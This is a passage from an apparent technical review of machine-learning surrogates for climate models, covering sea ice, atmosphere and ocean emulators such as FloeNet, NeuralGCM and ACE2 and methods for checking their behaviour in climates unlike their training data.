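The loss is smallest at r = r₀ / (1 + μ), which is never zero. With μ = 9 and r₀ = 1 W/m², an imbalance of 0.1 W/m² remains. If nothing opposed it, this would warm the atmosphere by about 0.3 kelvin per year. The penalty also acts only on training examples, so the imbalance may be larger in an unfamiliar climate. A correction built into the model closes the budget for any input. A penalty may still be the better choice when the training data themselves violate the conservation law, as a reanalysis does whenever new observations adjust its state.

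### Sea ice, one grid cell at a time

A budget constrains a surrogate much more tightly if it applies to every grid cell. Gregory, Bushuk and colleagues (2026), in *FloeNet*, tried this with a surrogate for SIS2, the sea ice model of the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. Every six hours, FloeNet predicts how much ice each cell gains by freezing, loses by melting and exchanges with its neighbours. The program then adds these amounts to the old mass, with melt as a negative number:

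m(t + Δt) = m(t) + Δt · (growth + melt + transport)

If the result is negative, the program spreads the shortfall over the three terms. For example, if a cell would end at −3 kg/m², the program usually adds 1 kg/m² to each term. The same rule applies to snow and to ice-covered area. The rule ensures that every change in mass has an entry in the budget, but the entries can be wrong. For instance, when the program adds mass to the transport term, transport creates a little ice instead of only moving it.

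For comparison, Gregory and colleagues trained a network of the same type, with the same forcings, to predict the new state of the ice directly. They trained both networks on the years 1969–2005 of a simulation driven by reanalysis, then ran them with atmosphere and ocean conditions from CM4, a coupled climate model. One test covered 140 years of pre-industrial conditions. In the other, carbon dioxide rose by 1 percent a year for 140 years, which quadrupled it.

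| Arctic sea ice volume | FloeNet | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, 2006–2022 | +40 km³ | +1,175 km³ |
| Average error, pre-industrial | +2,645 km³ | +3,470 km³ |
| Average error, rising CO2 | +1,389 km³ | +2,616 km³ |
| Rate of decline, rising CO2 | 21% too fast | 28% too fast |

FloeNet did better in every test. It also followed year-to-year changes in volume more closely, with correlations of at least 0.76 in the Arctic and about 0.96 in the Antarctic in all three climates. The totals make the direct network look more accurate than it was, because in the pre-industrial run its ice was too thick north of Greenland and too thin on the Pacific side, and these errors partly cancelled.

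The two networks' average volume errors differed by about 800 to 1,200 km³ in every climate. By this measure, the budget made the surrogate more accurate in general, but helped no more in unfamiliar climates than in the familiar one. FloeNet's error still grew considerably outside the training climate. Its ice was too thick in both the colder pre-industrial run and the warmer run, so it was not simply reproducing the training climate, which would have made the pre-industrial ice too thin. Gregory and colleagues suspect that the error arises because FloeNet has no energy budget and may therefore freeze more water than the loss of heat allows.

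Other design choices had large effects. In present-day tests, a different type of network with the same budget rule roughly doubled the typical error in Arctic ice thickness, from about 10 to 20 cm. A five-day time step nearly tripled the error. Three versions of FloeNet that differed only in random seed had errors ranging from 9.8 to 11.0 cm.

The forcings also made the task easier for both networks. They include the stresses on the ice from wind and water, which equal each other wherever the parent model's ice covers less than 15 percent of a cell, so either network could locate the correct ice edge from its inputs. Gregory and colleagues concentrate on thickness and volume, which are harder to infer. A surrogate coupled to a learned atmosphere and ocean would not have inputs that reveal the correct ice edge.

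### A solver for the large-scale flow

NeuralGCM computes the large-scale flow with a physics solver and learns the rest. Its state, as Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) describe in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, consists of two variables for the horizontal wind, plus temperature, surface pressure, water vapour, cloud liquid and cloud ice. The rate of change has two parts:

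dx/dt = D(x) + N(column, b; θ)

D is the dynamical core, which moves air, heat and water between columns of the atmosphere. N is a neural network that represents clouds, radiation, rain and turbulence within one column, using the same parameters θ everywhere on Earth. Its inputs are the column's state, the horizontal gradients of that state, sunlight, sea surface temperature and sea ice.

Developers of earlier hybrid models usually trained the network offline and then inserted it into the host model. Kochkov and colleagues trained it inside the running model and gradually lengthened the rollouts. For this, the training program needs to know how a change in θ affects the state many steps later. If S is the complete update, solver and network together, then for two steps

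dx₂/dθ = ∂S/∂θ + (∂S/∂x) · (dx₁/dθ)

The term ∂S/∂θ is the direct effect of θ on the second step. The product carries forward the effect of θ on the first step, including any heat that the wind has moved to another column. Offline training omits this product, but NeuralGCM's differentiable core lets the program compute it through hundreds of steps.

The core also gives ocean warming a route to land. Suppose that a warmer tropical ocean heats the lower half of the atmosphere above it by 2 kelvin, while the air over a nearby continent stays the same. The thickness of a layer of air between pressures p₁ and p₂ depends on its mean temperature T:

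Δz = (R_d T / g) · ln(p₁ / p₂)

R_d is the gas constant of dry air and g is gravitational acceleration. Each kelvin of warming thickens the layer between 1,000 and 500 hPa by about 20 metres, so the 500 hPa level rises by about 41 metres over the ocean. If the continent is 2,000 km away, the resulting slope accelerates the air by about 17 metres per second in a day. The Coriolis force could balance the effect of the slope farther from the equator, but it is too weak near the equator, so air flows until temperatures aloft are nearly equal.

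The learned column physics still has to translate warmer air aloft into a warmer land surface, but the hot, dry columns of today's summers may provide enough examples. Zhang and Merlis point out that ACE2, which has no dynamical core, also warms land more than ocean after training on simulations of several climates, so a core is not the only way to get the land warming right.

A dynamical core does not guarantee success either. In the original 2023 tests, NeuralGCM showed some of the expected changes when the ocean was 1 or 2 kelvin warmer, but its response was wrong at 4 kelvin, and the warmed runs drifted. Even with observed sea surface temperatures, only 22 of 37 forty-year runs finished. The later versions in AIMIP warmed the land correctly at 4 kelvin, but the earlier model had a dynamical core too. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation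 observations* (2024) reports much better stability, but the model's developers still trained several versions with different random seeds and kept the most stable one.

Kochkov and colleagues also compared forecasts for the years after training. GraphCast's errors tended to grow from 2018 to 2022, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. Again, the core was not the only difference between the models, since GraphCast also used a much finer grid and a different training loss. A cleaner test would keep the core and replace only the column physics. The 2024 paper suggests coupling the core to conventional parameterizations, though its aim is to improve the parameterizations.

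The core also doesn't model clouds, so the network has to. Kochkov and colleagues expect that training on short forecasts will not be enough for it to learn cloud feedbacks, which matter greatly for climate but have little effect on weather over a few days.

### Radiation from physics, rain from nearby air

Mahesh and colleagues made the opposite division of labour, leaving the flow to a network and computing the effect of carbon dioxide with physics. They used an early version of ACE, whose parent model, EAMv2, ran with a repeating year of SST and the greenhouse gases of 2010. This version of ACE has no carbon dioxide input. At each six-hour step, a standard radiation code calculates the heating rate Q at every level twice, once for the 2010 concentration and once for N times as much. The program adds the difference to the temperature:

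T′ = T + Δt · (Q_N − Q₁)

They let this extra term fade over days to weeks in the stratosphere, which adjusts quickly. In the lower atmosphere, the term is only about 0.1 kelvin per day, or 0.025 kelvin per step. The radiation code turns an unfamiliar forcing into slightly warmer air, which is common in the network's training data. Transformed inputs such as relative humidity help learned schemes in a similar way.

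With SST fixed, extra carbon dioxide should reduce rainfall within days. The air loses less heat by radiation, so it needs less heat from condensation. Mahesh and colleagues turned this into a test that needs no radiation code. They warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere by the same h kelvin per day. The stratospheric cooling cancels part of the warming, which leaves a net heating of about 707 hPa of air, or 7,210 kg/m². With a heat capacity of 1,005 J/kg per kelvin, the extra heat is

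ΔR = 7,210 · 1,005 · h / 86,400 = 83.9 h W/m²

In EAMv2, latent heat makes up 81 percent of the heat that the air receives from the surface by evaporation and direct contact. If this share stays the same, h = 0.1 requires 6.8 W/m² less latent heat, which reduces precipitation by 0.26 mm per day if it all falls as rain and 0.23 mm if it all falls as snow. A surrogate whose reduction is outside this range violates the energy budget, the water budget or both.

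The original ACE failed this test. In the carbon dioxide experiment, its simulated rainfall increased while evaporation decreased. Mahesh and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a spurious link between warmth and rain, because the warm tropics are also the rainiest region, and therefore responded to warming everywhere with more rain everywhere.

They changed the network and kept the training data. The new version predicts rain, evaporation and radiation at each place from a patch of only three by three grid cells. A second addition, which uses one column at a time, helps to step the atmosphere forward. The table shows how several versions responded to quadrupled carbon dioxide:

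| Version of ACE | Response of rain and evaporation |
|---|---|
| Original | Rain increases, evaporation decreases |
| Original, rain rescaled to close the water budget | Wrong size |
| Original, evaporation rescaled to close the water budget | Wrong sign |
| Local prediction of rain and evaporation only | About 0.02 mm/day instead of 0.11 |
| Both local networks, trained together with the global one | Close to EAMv2 |

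Closing the water budget was therefore not enough, and the result depended on which term was corrected to close it. Training the parts together also mattered, because adding a local network to a finished global one gave too weak a response. A version limited to a single column was too local and had larger errors in ten-year runs. Gregory and colleagues found weak evidence that locality also helps for sea ice. Networks that used a smaller surrounding area generally did better, though chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gain.

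Mahesh and colleagues chose their design using the response to quadrupled carbon dioxide, so the other concentrations are a fairer test. They ran 96 one-month simulations at each of several concentrations, from half to eight times the 2010 level, and the global response stayed close to EAMv2's. The regional pattern was less accurate, and rain increased too little over land in South America, Africa, India and China. NeuralGCM, which also calculates rain column by column, gave a response with the correct sign when they connected it to the same radiation code. The size of that response can't be checked against NeuralGCM's training data, because ERA5 has no run with quadrupled carbon dioxide.

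This is good evidence that structure can fix a wrong response without new training data, but it covers only the first month, with SST held fixed and heating rates calculated for clear skies. Clark and colleagues object that the method leaves out the fast response of clouds and that nobody has shown it to work in long runs where the ocean can warm. The method also loses much of the surrogate's speed. The two radiation calculations take 16 seconds per step on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.35 seconds for the network on a graphics processor, though a faster radiation code could narrow this gap.

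### Seasons as a substitute for a warmer climate

Mahesh and colleagues needed a parent model they could run with more carbon dioxide. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose a test that uses only existing data, in which a network trained on one season must predict another. The idea comes from emergent constraints, which use observable behaviour to judge how well a climate model projects the future. For example, the response of snow to spring warming indicates how strongly snow loss will amplify long-term warming.

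They measure how much conditions differ between seasons with the energy distance, which they also used to detect the shift in ERA5 since 1979. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, this distance is 0.14 if their means differ by 0.5, and 0.54 if they differ by 1. Doubling a small shift therefore roughly quadruples the distance.

To test whether seasons are a fair substitute, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues designed 200 small networks with random sizes and training settings. Each network predicted a month's rainfall at one location from the temperature, the water vapour in the column and the height of the 500 hPa level. They trained each design twice in each of four regions (the tropics and mid-latitudes of each hemisphere), once on the cooler season to predict the warmer one, and once on 1979–1988 to predict 2019–2025.

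In three of the four regions, designs that did better in the new season also did better after 40 years of warming. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found this link unreliable where warming has too little effect to separate good designs from poor ones. Developers can check for this beforehand by comparing how much the designs' errors grow in each test.

The correlation could also arise because some designs fit rainfall better everywhere, which would improve both scores without any special ability to handle new conditions. The warming in the test was also modest, and the task involved no rollout. A seasonal test can rule out fragile designs with little effort, but a good score is weak evidence that a design will work with an ocean 4 kelvin warmer.

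Stanley-Clamp and colleagues then applied the test to seven network designs for ClimSim, the dataset of air columns, including five of the best entries in its public competition. They trained 336 networks, each on one season in one region, and tested them on the other three seasons. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by that of a network trained on the test season:

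e(i, j) = error of network i in season j / error of network j in season j

Suppose a network trained on winter data has an error of 0.8 in winter and 1.5 in summer, while a network trained on summer data has an error of 1.2 in summer. The winter network's error nearly doubles from winter to summer, but its summer error is only 1.25 times the summer network's, because summer is harder for both networks to predict.

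The ratio tended to rise with the energy distance for all seven designs, but the correlations were moderate (0.34 to 0.54) and there were exceptions. For surface radiation, networks trained on winter did better in spring than in autumn, although spring was farther from winter by overall energy distance. Spring was closer in the temperatures that control radiation, but the many other variables in the measure obscured this. For cloud changes in the lower atmosphere, networks trained on autumn predicted summer better than those trained on summer, probably because the autumn data covered almost the whole summer range.

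### Clear skies and cloudy skies

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues looked for a remedy in decomposition, which divides a task into parts that work the same way in every season. They tried it on two quantities, the sunlight that the surface absorbs and the heat radiation that it receives from the air. The starting point was a set of physical formulas with 38 adjustable coefficients. It calculates each flux F separately for clear and cloudy skies and mixes the results according to a cloudiness w between 0 and 1:

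F = (1 − w) · F_clear + w · F_cloudy

The decomposed model keeps this equation but replaces the formulas with four small networks, one for each flux under each kind of sky. Each network receives only the inputs relevant to its flux and sky. For example, the network for heat radiation under clear skies receives air temperature, humidity, surface pressure and the heat radiated upwards by the surface. The physical formulas supply w, which stays fixed during training.

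The physical formulas lost the least accuracy in a new season but were the least accurate in the training season. Two ordinary networks were the most accurate in the training season and lost the most accuracy in a new one. The decomposed model lost less accuracy than the ordinary networks in new seasons and was much more accurate than the formulas in the training season. This pattern held for all four training seasons and across ten random seeds.

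The models in the comparison differed in several ways. The decomposed model used both separate regimes and selected inputs, so the experiment cannot show which of these helped. It also had 2.1 million parameters, about a quarter as many as either ordinary network, and slightly different training settings. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues chose the regimes by hand, which is easy for clear and cloudy skies but harder for convection. They did not run any of these models inside a climate model.

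The simpler of the two ordinary networks lost accuracy faster than the decomposed model and the formulas, but it was still the most accurate of the three in every season tested. As an invented example, if the network's error rose from 10 to 15 while the decomposed model's rose from 14 to 16, the network would be less robust but still the better choice in both seasons. The decomposed model would overtake it only if the network kept losing accuracy faster under a shift larger than any in the seasonal data.

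## Checking a surrogate before a projection relies on it

How much loss of accuracy is acceptable outside a surrogate's training range depends on how the surrogate is used. A water company that wants a thousand more samples of a climate its modellers have already simulated hardly needs the surrogate to work outside that range, while a government that asks what would follow a collapse of the Atlantic circulation needs it to work entirely outside.

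### Sorting uses by distance from the training data

| Use | What is new for the surrogate | What a wrong answer could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larger ensembles of a simulated scenario | Only the weather | A flood wall built for the wrong storm |
| Filling in between scenarios | New mixtures of forcings, mostly within range | Poor local rainfall estimates where aerosols change |
| Attribution of past changes | A recent world without greenhouse emissions | Adaptation money spent on the wrong cause |
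| Hotter futures | Warmer oceans and moister air than in training, unless the parent model simulated them | Hospitals and power grids too small for the heat |
| Solar geoengineering | High carbon dioxide with less sunlight | Unexpected drought |
| Abrupt change | A regime without examples | False reassurance about an irreversible loss |

Errors in the first two uses are the easiest to find because the parent model can simulate some of the same cases. Gavin Schmidt gives this as a main reason for trusting emulators in the uses he considers successful: model tuning, scenario filling, attribution, forecasting and larger ensembles. In Tandon's interviews, Doug McNeall of the Met Office also sees promise in using AI to emulate or speed up physics-based models, rather than relying only on data-driven ones.

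Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, list similar uses. They also see a potential role in projections, but call that role "unclear" for tipping points and "what if" questions, which may need physics-based modelling.

Attribution needs more caution than Schmidt's list suggests. ACE2-ERA5 simulated no land warming when it was run with observed ocean temperatures and fixed carbon dioxide, so using it for attribution would assign all the land warming to carbon dioxide and none to the warmer ocean. A surrogate trained on a physical model can be checked against that model run with the same settings, but ERA5 is a reanalysis of the observed climate and has no fixed-carbon-dioxide run to compare with.

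Solar geoengineering would reflect sunlight, for example with particles high in the atmosphere, to offset greenhouse warming. If it held ocean temperatures steady while carbon dioxide stayed high, the carbon dioxide would still reduce global rainfall. The original ACE model has no carbon dioxide input, but when Mahesh and colleagues added the gas's heating effect over a fixed ocean, the model's rainfall increased. A planner who relied on the model could therefore have expected more rain instead of less.

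### Measuring the distance

Before running the surrogate, a developer can compare the planned inputs with the training inputs. The simplest method is to count the values outside the training range, but this can make a large shift look small. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test* (Subel and Zanna, 2026) compared a model's pre-industrial ocean with its ocean around the time carbon dioxide had doubled. In each region, at most 0.7 percent of the warmer ocean's temperature and salinity values in the upper 1,000 metres fell outside the pre-industrial range.

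A range that pools all places and seasons is too wide to be useful, so the comparison should cover each place and calendar month separately. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* notes that a 2-kelvin change may fit within the yearly range of a mid-latitude ocean but exceeds the whole seasonal cycle in much of the tropics.

Unusual combinations need a measure that accounts for correlation. For two inputs, the Mahalanobis distance D is given by

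D² = (s² − 2rsc + c²) / (1 − r²)

Here s and c are the departures of SST and carbon dioxide from their training averages, in standard deviations, and r is their correlation. With r = 0.95, D is 1.5 if both inputs are 1.5 standard deviations above average, but 9.5 if SST is that far above average and carbon dioxide is equally far below. Both cases would pass a check of each input's range separately.

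A large distance is a warning, but it does not show whether the unusual inputs matter for the result. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that errors generally grew with distance. They tested seven emulator designs for columns of air, which is too narrow a basis for their conclusion that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training distribution. Distance also cannot reveal a missing input, such as aerosols in ACE2.

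### Spot checks against the parent model

A spot check compares the surrogate with a few parent simulations that developers did not use for training or design choices. The most informative cases are at the edges of the intended use and include the combinations of conditions least like the training data. The runs must also be long enough for the response to develop.

Short tests of a surrogate are not enough, as *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) shows. Under human supervision, AI agents changed groups of weights in the emulator ACE2-ERA5 and mapped the effects on a six-hour forecast. The team used these maps to make 41 predictions about year-long runs, and 12 came true.

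Changing the carbon dioxide input also barely affected a six-hour forecast by ACE2-ERA5. But in a run of the related ACE2-SHiELD, holding carbon dioxide fixed removed about 86 percent of the 1995–2014 trend in the height of a mid-level pressure surface. Comparing forecasts over a single six-hour step would therefore be a poor test of how a model responds to carbon dioxide over decades.

One long run may not be enough either. Pantiukhin and colleagues edited a version of NeuralGCM to make it more stable, then ran it six times from the same state with different random seeds. Over five years, the typical temperature error at a height of about 1.5 km was roughly 0.5 kelvin in five of the runs. In the sixth, it reached 1.05 kelvin as the air over the North Pole became persistently too cold in winter.

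Agreement with the parent leaves the parent's own errors undetected. It also covers only the cases that the developer chose.

### Budgets and effects that travel too fast

Some checks don't require a run of the parent model. Ullrich and colleagues suggest checking that a surrogate conserves mass, never produces negative amounts of water, and does not oversaturate the air near the ground. Under greenhouse warming, water vapour should increase by about 7 percent per kelvin and global rainfall by 1 to 2 percent per kelvin. The rainfall figure is lower than the 3 percent expected when only the ocean warms, because carbon dioxide itself suppresses rain.

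An energy audit would catch a fault like the one in ACE2-SOM, where the air warmed faster than the energy supply allowed. But the global budget can balance even when the regional pattern is wrong. Ullrich and colleagues also point out that conserving mass and energy does not usefully constrain climate sensitivity.

They also propose a causality test. The developer disturbs the air at a single grid point and measures how far the effect has spread after one six-hour step. In that time, a pressure disturbance moving at about the speed of sound, 340 metres per second, can travel about 7,300 km. Water vapour carried by a wind of 100 metres per second travels about 2,200 km. If the disturbance changes the forecast on the opposite side of the Earth after one step, the network is using a correlation that no physical signal could produce.

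Modellers also test physics-based models on simplified planets, which surrogates may be unable to represent. Ullrich and colleagues started the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator, the type of network ACE is based on, from an atmosphere that was the same at every longitude. It produced the expected large-scale wave, but the outlines of continents and mountains also appeared. The network had learned the Earth's geography during training, which is a serious fault for studying other planets but not necessarily for projecting climate.

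Ullrich and colleagues cite another study in which Pangu-Weather responded realistically to four idealised disturbances, including steady heating in the tropics. But the model also cooled steadily in ten-day forecasts, so responding realistically to disturbances does not guarantee a stable climate.

### Changing one forcing at a time

The next check is to raise SST with carbon dioxide fixed, then raise carbon dioxide with SST fixed, and then change each of the other inputs alone in the same way. Comparing each response with a run of the parent model shows whether the surrogate fails to separate the inputs' effects, as Clark and colleagues showed for ACE2-SOM.

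The sum of the separate responses should also be compared with the response to all forcings together:

interaction = R(all) − [R(SST) + R(CO₂) + R(other)]

Real feedbacks can depend on one another, so a nonzero interaction is not necessarily an error. Without single-forcing runs of the parent model, this calculation describes only the surrogate. A surrogate can also respond correctly to each forcing alone and still get the combined response wrong, so the check should include a parent run with all the forcings changed together.

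### Maps of the response to ocean temperature

Warming a small patch of ocean can change clouds thousands of kilometres away. Climate modellers map such effects with Green's functions, which give the response of a chosen quantity to a small change at each location. The quantity here is N, the net energy the planet gains at the top of the atmosphere.

An international protocol divides the ocean into 109 overlapping patches. The modeller warms one patch by up to 2 kelvin at its centre, runs the model for ten years, and repeats the run with the patch cooled. Doing this for every patch, plus a 20-year control run, takes 2,200 simulated years. The sensitivity to patch p is

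gₚ = ΔNₚ / ΔSₚ

where ΔNₚ is the change in N and ΔSₚ the change in the average temperature of the ice-free ocean. For a tropical patch, ΔSₚ is only about 0.016 kelvin, so small random changes in N matter. If N varies by 0.2 W/m² from year to year, the uncertainty from comparing ten warm years with ten cool ones is

0.2 · √(2/10) / (2 · 0.016) = 2.8 W/m² per kelvin

The uncertainty in the difference between two models is about 4, so only differences above about 8 are clear evidence of disagreement.

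Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, ran the protocol with the physics-based model EAMv3 and with a version of ACE2 trained on 51 years of its output. On their computers, the full set of simulations would take 331 days with EAMv3 and 2.3 days with ACE2. Both models generally lost energy when the western tropical Pacific warmed and gained energy when cooler subtropical waters warmed. This fits the known behaviour of clouds. Warming in the western Pacific spreads through the upper air and favours low, reflective cloud farther east, while warming directly beneath that cloud thins it.

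The sensitivity maps from ACE2 and EAMv3 had a correlation of 0.53 and differed clearly for many tropical patches, most of all in the eastern Pacific just north of the equator. ACE2's maps of the response to individual patches looked more accurate, with regional errors mostly below 5 W/m² in two of three examples. But large regional gains and losses nearly cancel in the global average, which changed by less than 0.5 W/m², so modest regional errors can make that average inaccurate. Wu and colleagues do not yet recommend this version of ACE2 as a substitute for EAMv3 in such studies.

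Adding up the patch responses gives an estimate of past changes in N:

N′(t) ≈ Σₚ sₚ(t) · ΔNₚ / A

Here sₚ(t) is the observed SST departure at the patch's centre, and A is the 2 kelvin used in the experiment. Suppose warming a western patch by 2 kelvin changes N by −0.4 W/m², and warming an eastern patch by the same amount changes it by +0.2 W/m². In a year when the west is 0.5 kelvin warmer than normal and the east is 0.5 kelvin cooler, the patches contribute −0.10 and −0.05 W/m², respectively.

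A developer needs to check both the map and this reconstruction, because a surrogate can do well on one and badly on the other. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* reports that ACE2-ERA5 had a plausible map, but its reconstruction lacked the expected increase in energy loss as the ocean warmed. The ACE version trained on a US weather model had a noisy map with wrong signs in some regions, yet its reconstruction resembled those of physics-based models, possibly because errors cancelled.

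Green's functions also assume a nearly linear response, but in most of the models, including the physics-based ones, reconstructions from warm patches alone and from cool patches alone have opposite trends. A surrogate that does well on separate patches may still respond incorrectly to uniform warming, as cBottle did.

### An ocean surrogate in the climate of 6,000 years ago

Past climates include changes in forcing that the instrumental record lacks. In the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the seasons. Subel and Zanna used simulations of this period and of the pre-industrial climate from CESM2, a physics-based model. Unlike fossils and sediments, these simulations provide complete data to compare a surrogate's output with.

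Subel and Zanna's surrogate has about 85 million parameters and advances the ocean's temperature and salinity by one month at a time. The climate model CESM2 supplies the heat entering the ocean and the stress of wind and ice on its surface, while incoming sunlight is calculated from Earth's orbit. Subel and Zanna trained the network on 3,500 months of pre-industrial data and then tested it with mid-Holocene forcings. They also trained a second network on mid-Holocene data and tested it with pre-industrial forcings, with broadly similar results.

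In every region, at most 0.01 percent of temperature and salinity values fell outside the pre-industrial range. The test was therefore out-of-sample but mostly in-distribution, which is why Subel and Zanna chose it as a step to pass before attempting a warmer climate.

The heat flux from CESM2 already depends partly on CESM2's ocean temperature, so the inputs reveal some of the answer. To find out how much, Subel and Zanna built two comparison models without an ocean state. One is a linear regression that uses only the forcings directly above each point. The other is a network like the surrogate that sees the forcings everywhere but has no memory. The table gives the correlation of each model's predicted changes with those in CESM2:

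| Change between the two climates | Surrogate | Forcing-only network | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal temperature range, upper 500 m of the Pacific | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Temperature variability, upper 200 m worldwide | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Mean temperature, upper 1,000 m of the tropical Pacific | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Mean temperature, upper 150 m of the Atlantic | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

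The first two rows are good evidence that the surrogate had learned some ocean dynamics, but the last two are not, because the forcing-only network did about as well or better on them. The surrogate reproduced more of the size and depth of the mean changes than the comparison models did, but it had only about two-thirds of the correct amplitude for both the seasonal and the mean changes in the Pacific.

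The surrogate failed below 200 metres. For mean temperature, its map had a correlation of 0.37 with CESM2's in the upper 200 metres but only 0.01 between 200 and 1,000 metres. CESM2's ocean slowly cooled over wide areas, but the surrogate did not accumulate this cooling. Longer runs would probably not have helped, since the results had settled after about 75 years. Adding an input for the fresh water gained or lost through rain, evaporation and sea ice did not reliably help either. Subel and Zanna did not assess the ocean below 1,000 metres, where long-term trends remain an unsolved problem for such surrogates.

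Subel and Zanna suspect that their training method caused part of the failure. During training, the network always received the correct atmospheric forcing, so it could reduce its error by following that forcing instead of learning how the ocean evolves by itself. Slow changes also barely affect the loss. Subel and Zanna had given slowly changing layers extra weight to compensate, but this had little effect on the response.

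Lower error in the training climate did not ensure a better response. Subel and Zanna compared versions of each network saved during training. Most had errors between 0.18 and 0.36 kelvin in 100-year runs of their own climate, but their skill in the other climate varied widely. In the Pacific, versions with larger errors tended to respond better. In the Atlantic, the direction of the relationship depended on the network. Later in training, the two pre-industrial networks lost most of their skill, and their Pacific correlations averaged 0.21 and 0.12.

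A developer who kept the version with the lowest error could therefore have chosen one that responded badly. Subel and Zanna used the mid-Holocene results to identify the late decline and reported an earlier version, so their scores are not from a fully held-out test. But they did not pick the best version for each region, and they also report the range across versions.

The surrogate is well suited to studying how the upper ocean responds directly to wind and heat. Its weakness matters more for long projections, because the deep ocean takes up heat that would otherwise warm the surface, and expands as it warms. A surrogate that misses this deep warming could give a coastal planner the wrong rate of sea-level rise.

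### Agreement between surrogates

Comparing several surrogates can expose errors when no parent run is available, but only if their errors differ. Let σ be the typical error of one surrogate and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two. The typical error of the average of n surrogates is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If five surrogates each have an error with standard deviation σ = 1 kelvin, and their errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45 kelvin. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.6, that figure rises to 0.82 kelvin, while the spread among the surrogates is only σ√(1 − ρ) = 0.63 kelvin. Surrogates that all learned from ERA5 may have correlated errors like these. Agreement among surrogates is therefore weak evidence that they are right unless they differ in training data as well as design, although disagreement does show that at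 least one is wrong.

Ullrich and colleagues suggest also checking whether a surrogate's projection falls within the range of projections from physics-based models. If it falls outside that range, they warn against automatically blaming the surrogate, since the physics-based models may share a bias.

### Uncertainty ranges that are too narrow

An ensemble made by starting one surrogate from several states shows how much the weather varies, but it can't reveal an error that every run shares. Subel and Zanna's five runs differed by less than 0.00001 kelvin on average, while different 25-year periods in CESM2 differed by as much as 0.045 kelvin. The comparison is not quite even, because the five runs received the same repeating forcing, but their agreement was clearly not evidence of their accuracy.

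Generative models that produce varied outcomes can have the same problem. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator (2026)* describes two models that add local detail to coarse climate data. A reliable ensemble has a spread about equal to the typical error of its average. With inputs from the LUCIE emulator, the ratio of spread to error was 0.229 for east–west wind in both models. For temperature, it was 0.108 in one of them, which means the error was about nine times the spread.

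Conformal prediction turns past errors into a range with a stated chance of containing the truth. For a 90 percent range, a developer collects 99 prediction errors from cases withheld from training, ignores their signs, and takes the 90th smallest, q. The range is the new prediction plus or minus q. It contains the truth at least 90 percent of the time if the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the statistics. This guarantee no longer holds when the new case comes from a warmer climate than the old ones, because the cases are then not exchangeable.

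Suppose that a surrogate's errors in today's climate average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 kelvin. Then q is about 0.41. In a hotter future, a region should warm by 4 kelvin, but the surrogate produces only 80 percent of this and is 0.8 kelvin too cool on average:

| | Today's climate | Hotter climate |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0 K | −0.8 K |
| Spread of the ensemble | 0.25 K | 0.25 K |
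| Conformal range | ±0.41 K | ±0.41 K |
| Chance that the range contains the truth | 90% | 6% |

Neither the spread nor the conformal range reveals the problem. Giving more weight to the most relevant old cases can help when the two climates overlap, but not when the old data contain nothing like the new climate. It is better to calibrate the range on the parent model's simulations of a warm climate that were withheld from training. Even then, the range covers only the surrogate's error relative to its parent.

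Such ranges can be far from a forecast for the real world. For example, *GCMagicc v1* estimated the emulator's error by withholding one climate model at a time and comparing the predicted and simulated global warming. It then added randomly chosen errors to predictions based on ERA5, which gave a 5–95 percent range of 4.46 to 6.78 kelvin above 1850–1900 for 2081–2100 under SSP5-8.5. Even the lower end exceeds both the IPCC's central estimate and the median of the emulator's own ensemble. The paper states that this range is not a calibrated prediction interval for real-world warming.

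### Standard evaluations

A developer who chooses the tests can also choose flattering ones. Ullrich and colleagues make five recommendations to prevent this and to make surrogates easier to compare:

1. Build on the climate-modelling community's experience with model comparisons, and reuse its code, data and diagnostics.
2. Assemble a set of simplified tests of basic behaviour.
3. Compare machine-learning models with the other kinds of climate model.
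4. Develop an evaluation framework that scientists and users accept and can extend.
5. Find a trusted independent organisation to run regular comparisons.

They want every group to report all the agreed scores, with open code and data in a common format. Groups could more easily optimise a single overall score without improving their models.

Pallotta, Duan and colleagues (2026) did part of this in *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*. They used the PCMDI Metrics Package (PMP), software for evaluating physics-based climate models from the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They ran ACE2-ERA5 and three versions of NeuralGCM with observed ocean temperatures and compared them with atmosphere-only runs of physics-based models.

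The package scores average climate, large-scale patterns of variability, monsoons and rainfall. For 1981–2013, ACE2's seasonal maps had smaller errors than the median model for most variables. Its rainfall maps had a correlation of about 0.95 with observations, compared with about 0.7 for the only rainfall-producing version of NeuralGCM that was stable for the whole period. The evaluation also exposed instability in NeuralGCM. All ten runs of the original version were stable after a pressure correction, but only three runs of one later version, and no runs of the other, reached the end of 2014.

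These scores show how well a surrogate reproduces the recent climate. They are less informative about projections, because the period they cover overlaps with the training data and ERA5 is the reference for most variables. Pallotta and colleagues suggest that switching to a different dataset of observed ocean temperatures tests extrapolation, but two datasets of the same ocean differ far less than two climates. ACE2-ERA5 scored well here, although its land warming depends on the wrong input.

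PCMDI has begun applying the package to the AIMIP models, with interactive plots on the page *AIMIP (PROTOTYPE)*. This is progress towards independent evaluation, although Livermore researchers worked with Ai2 on the version of ACE2 that Wu and colleagues tested.

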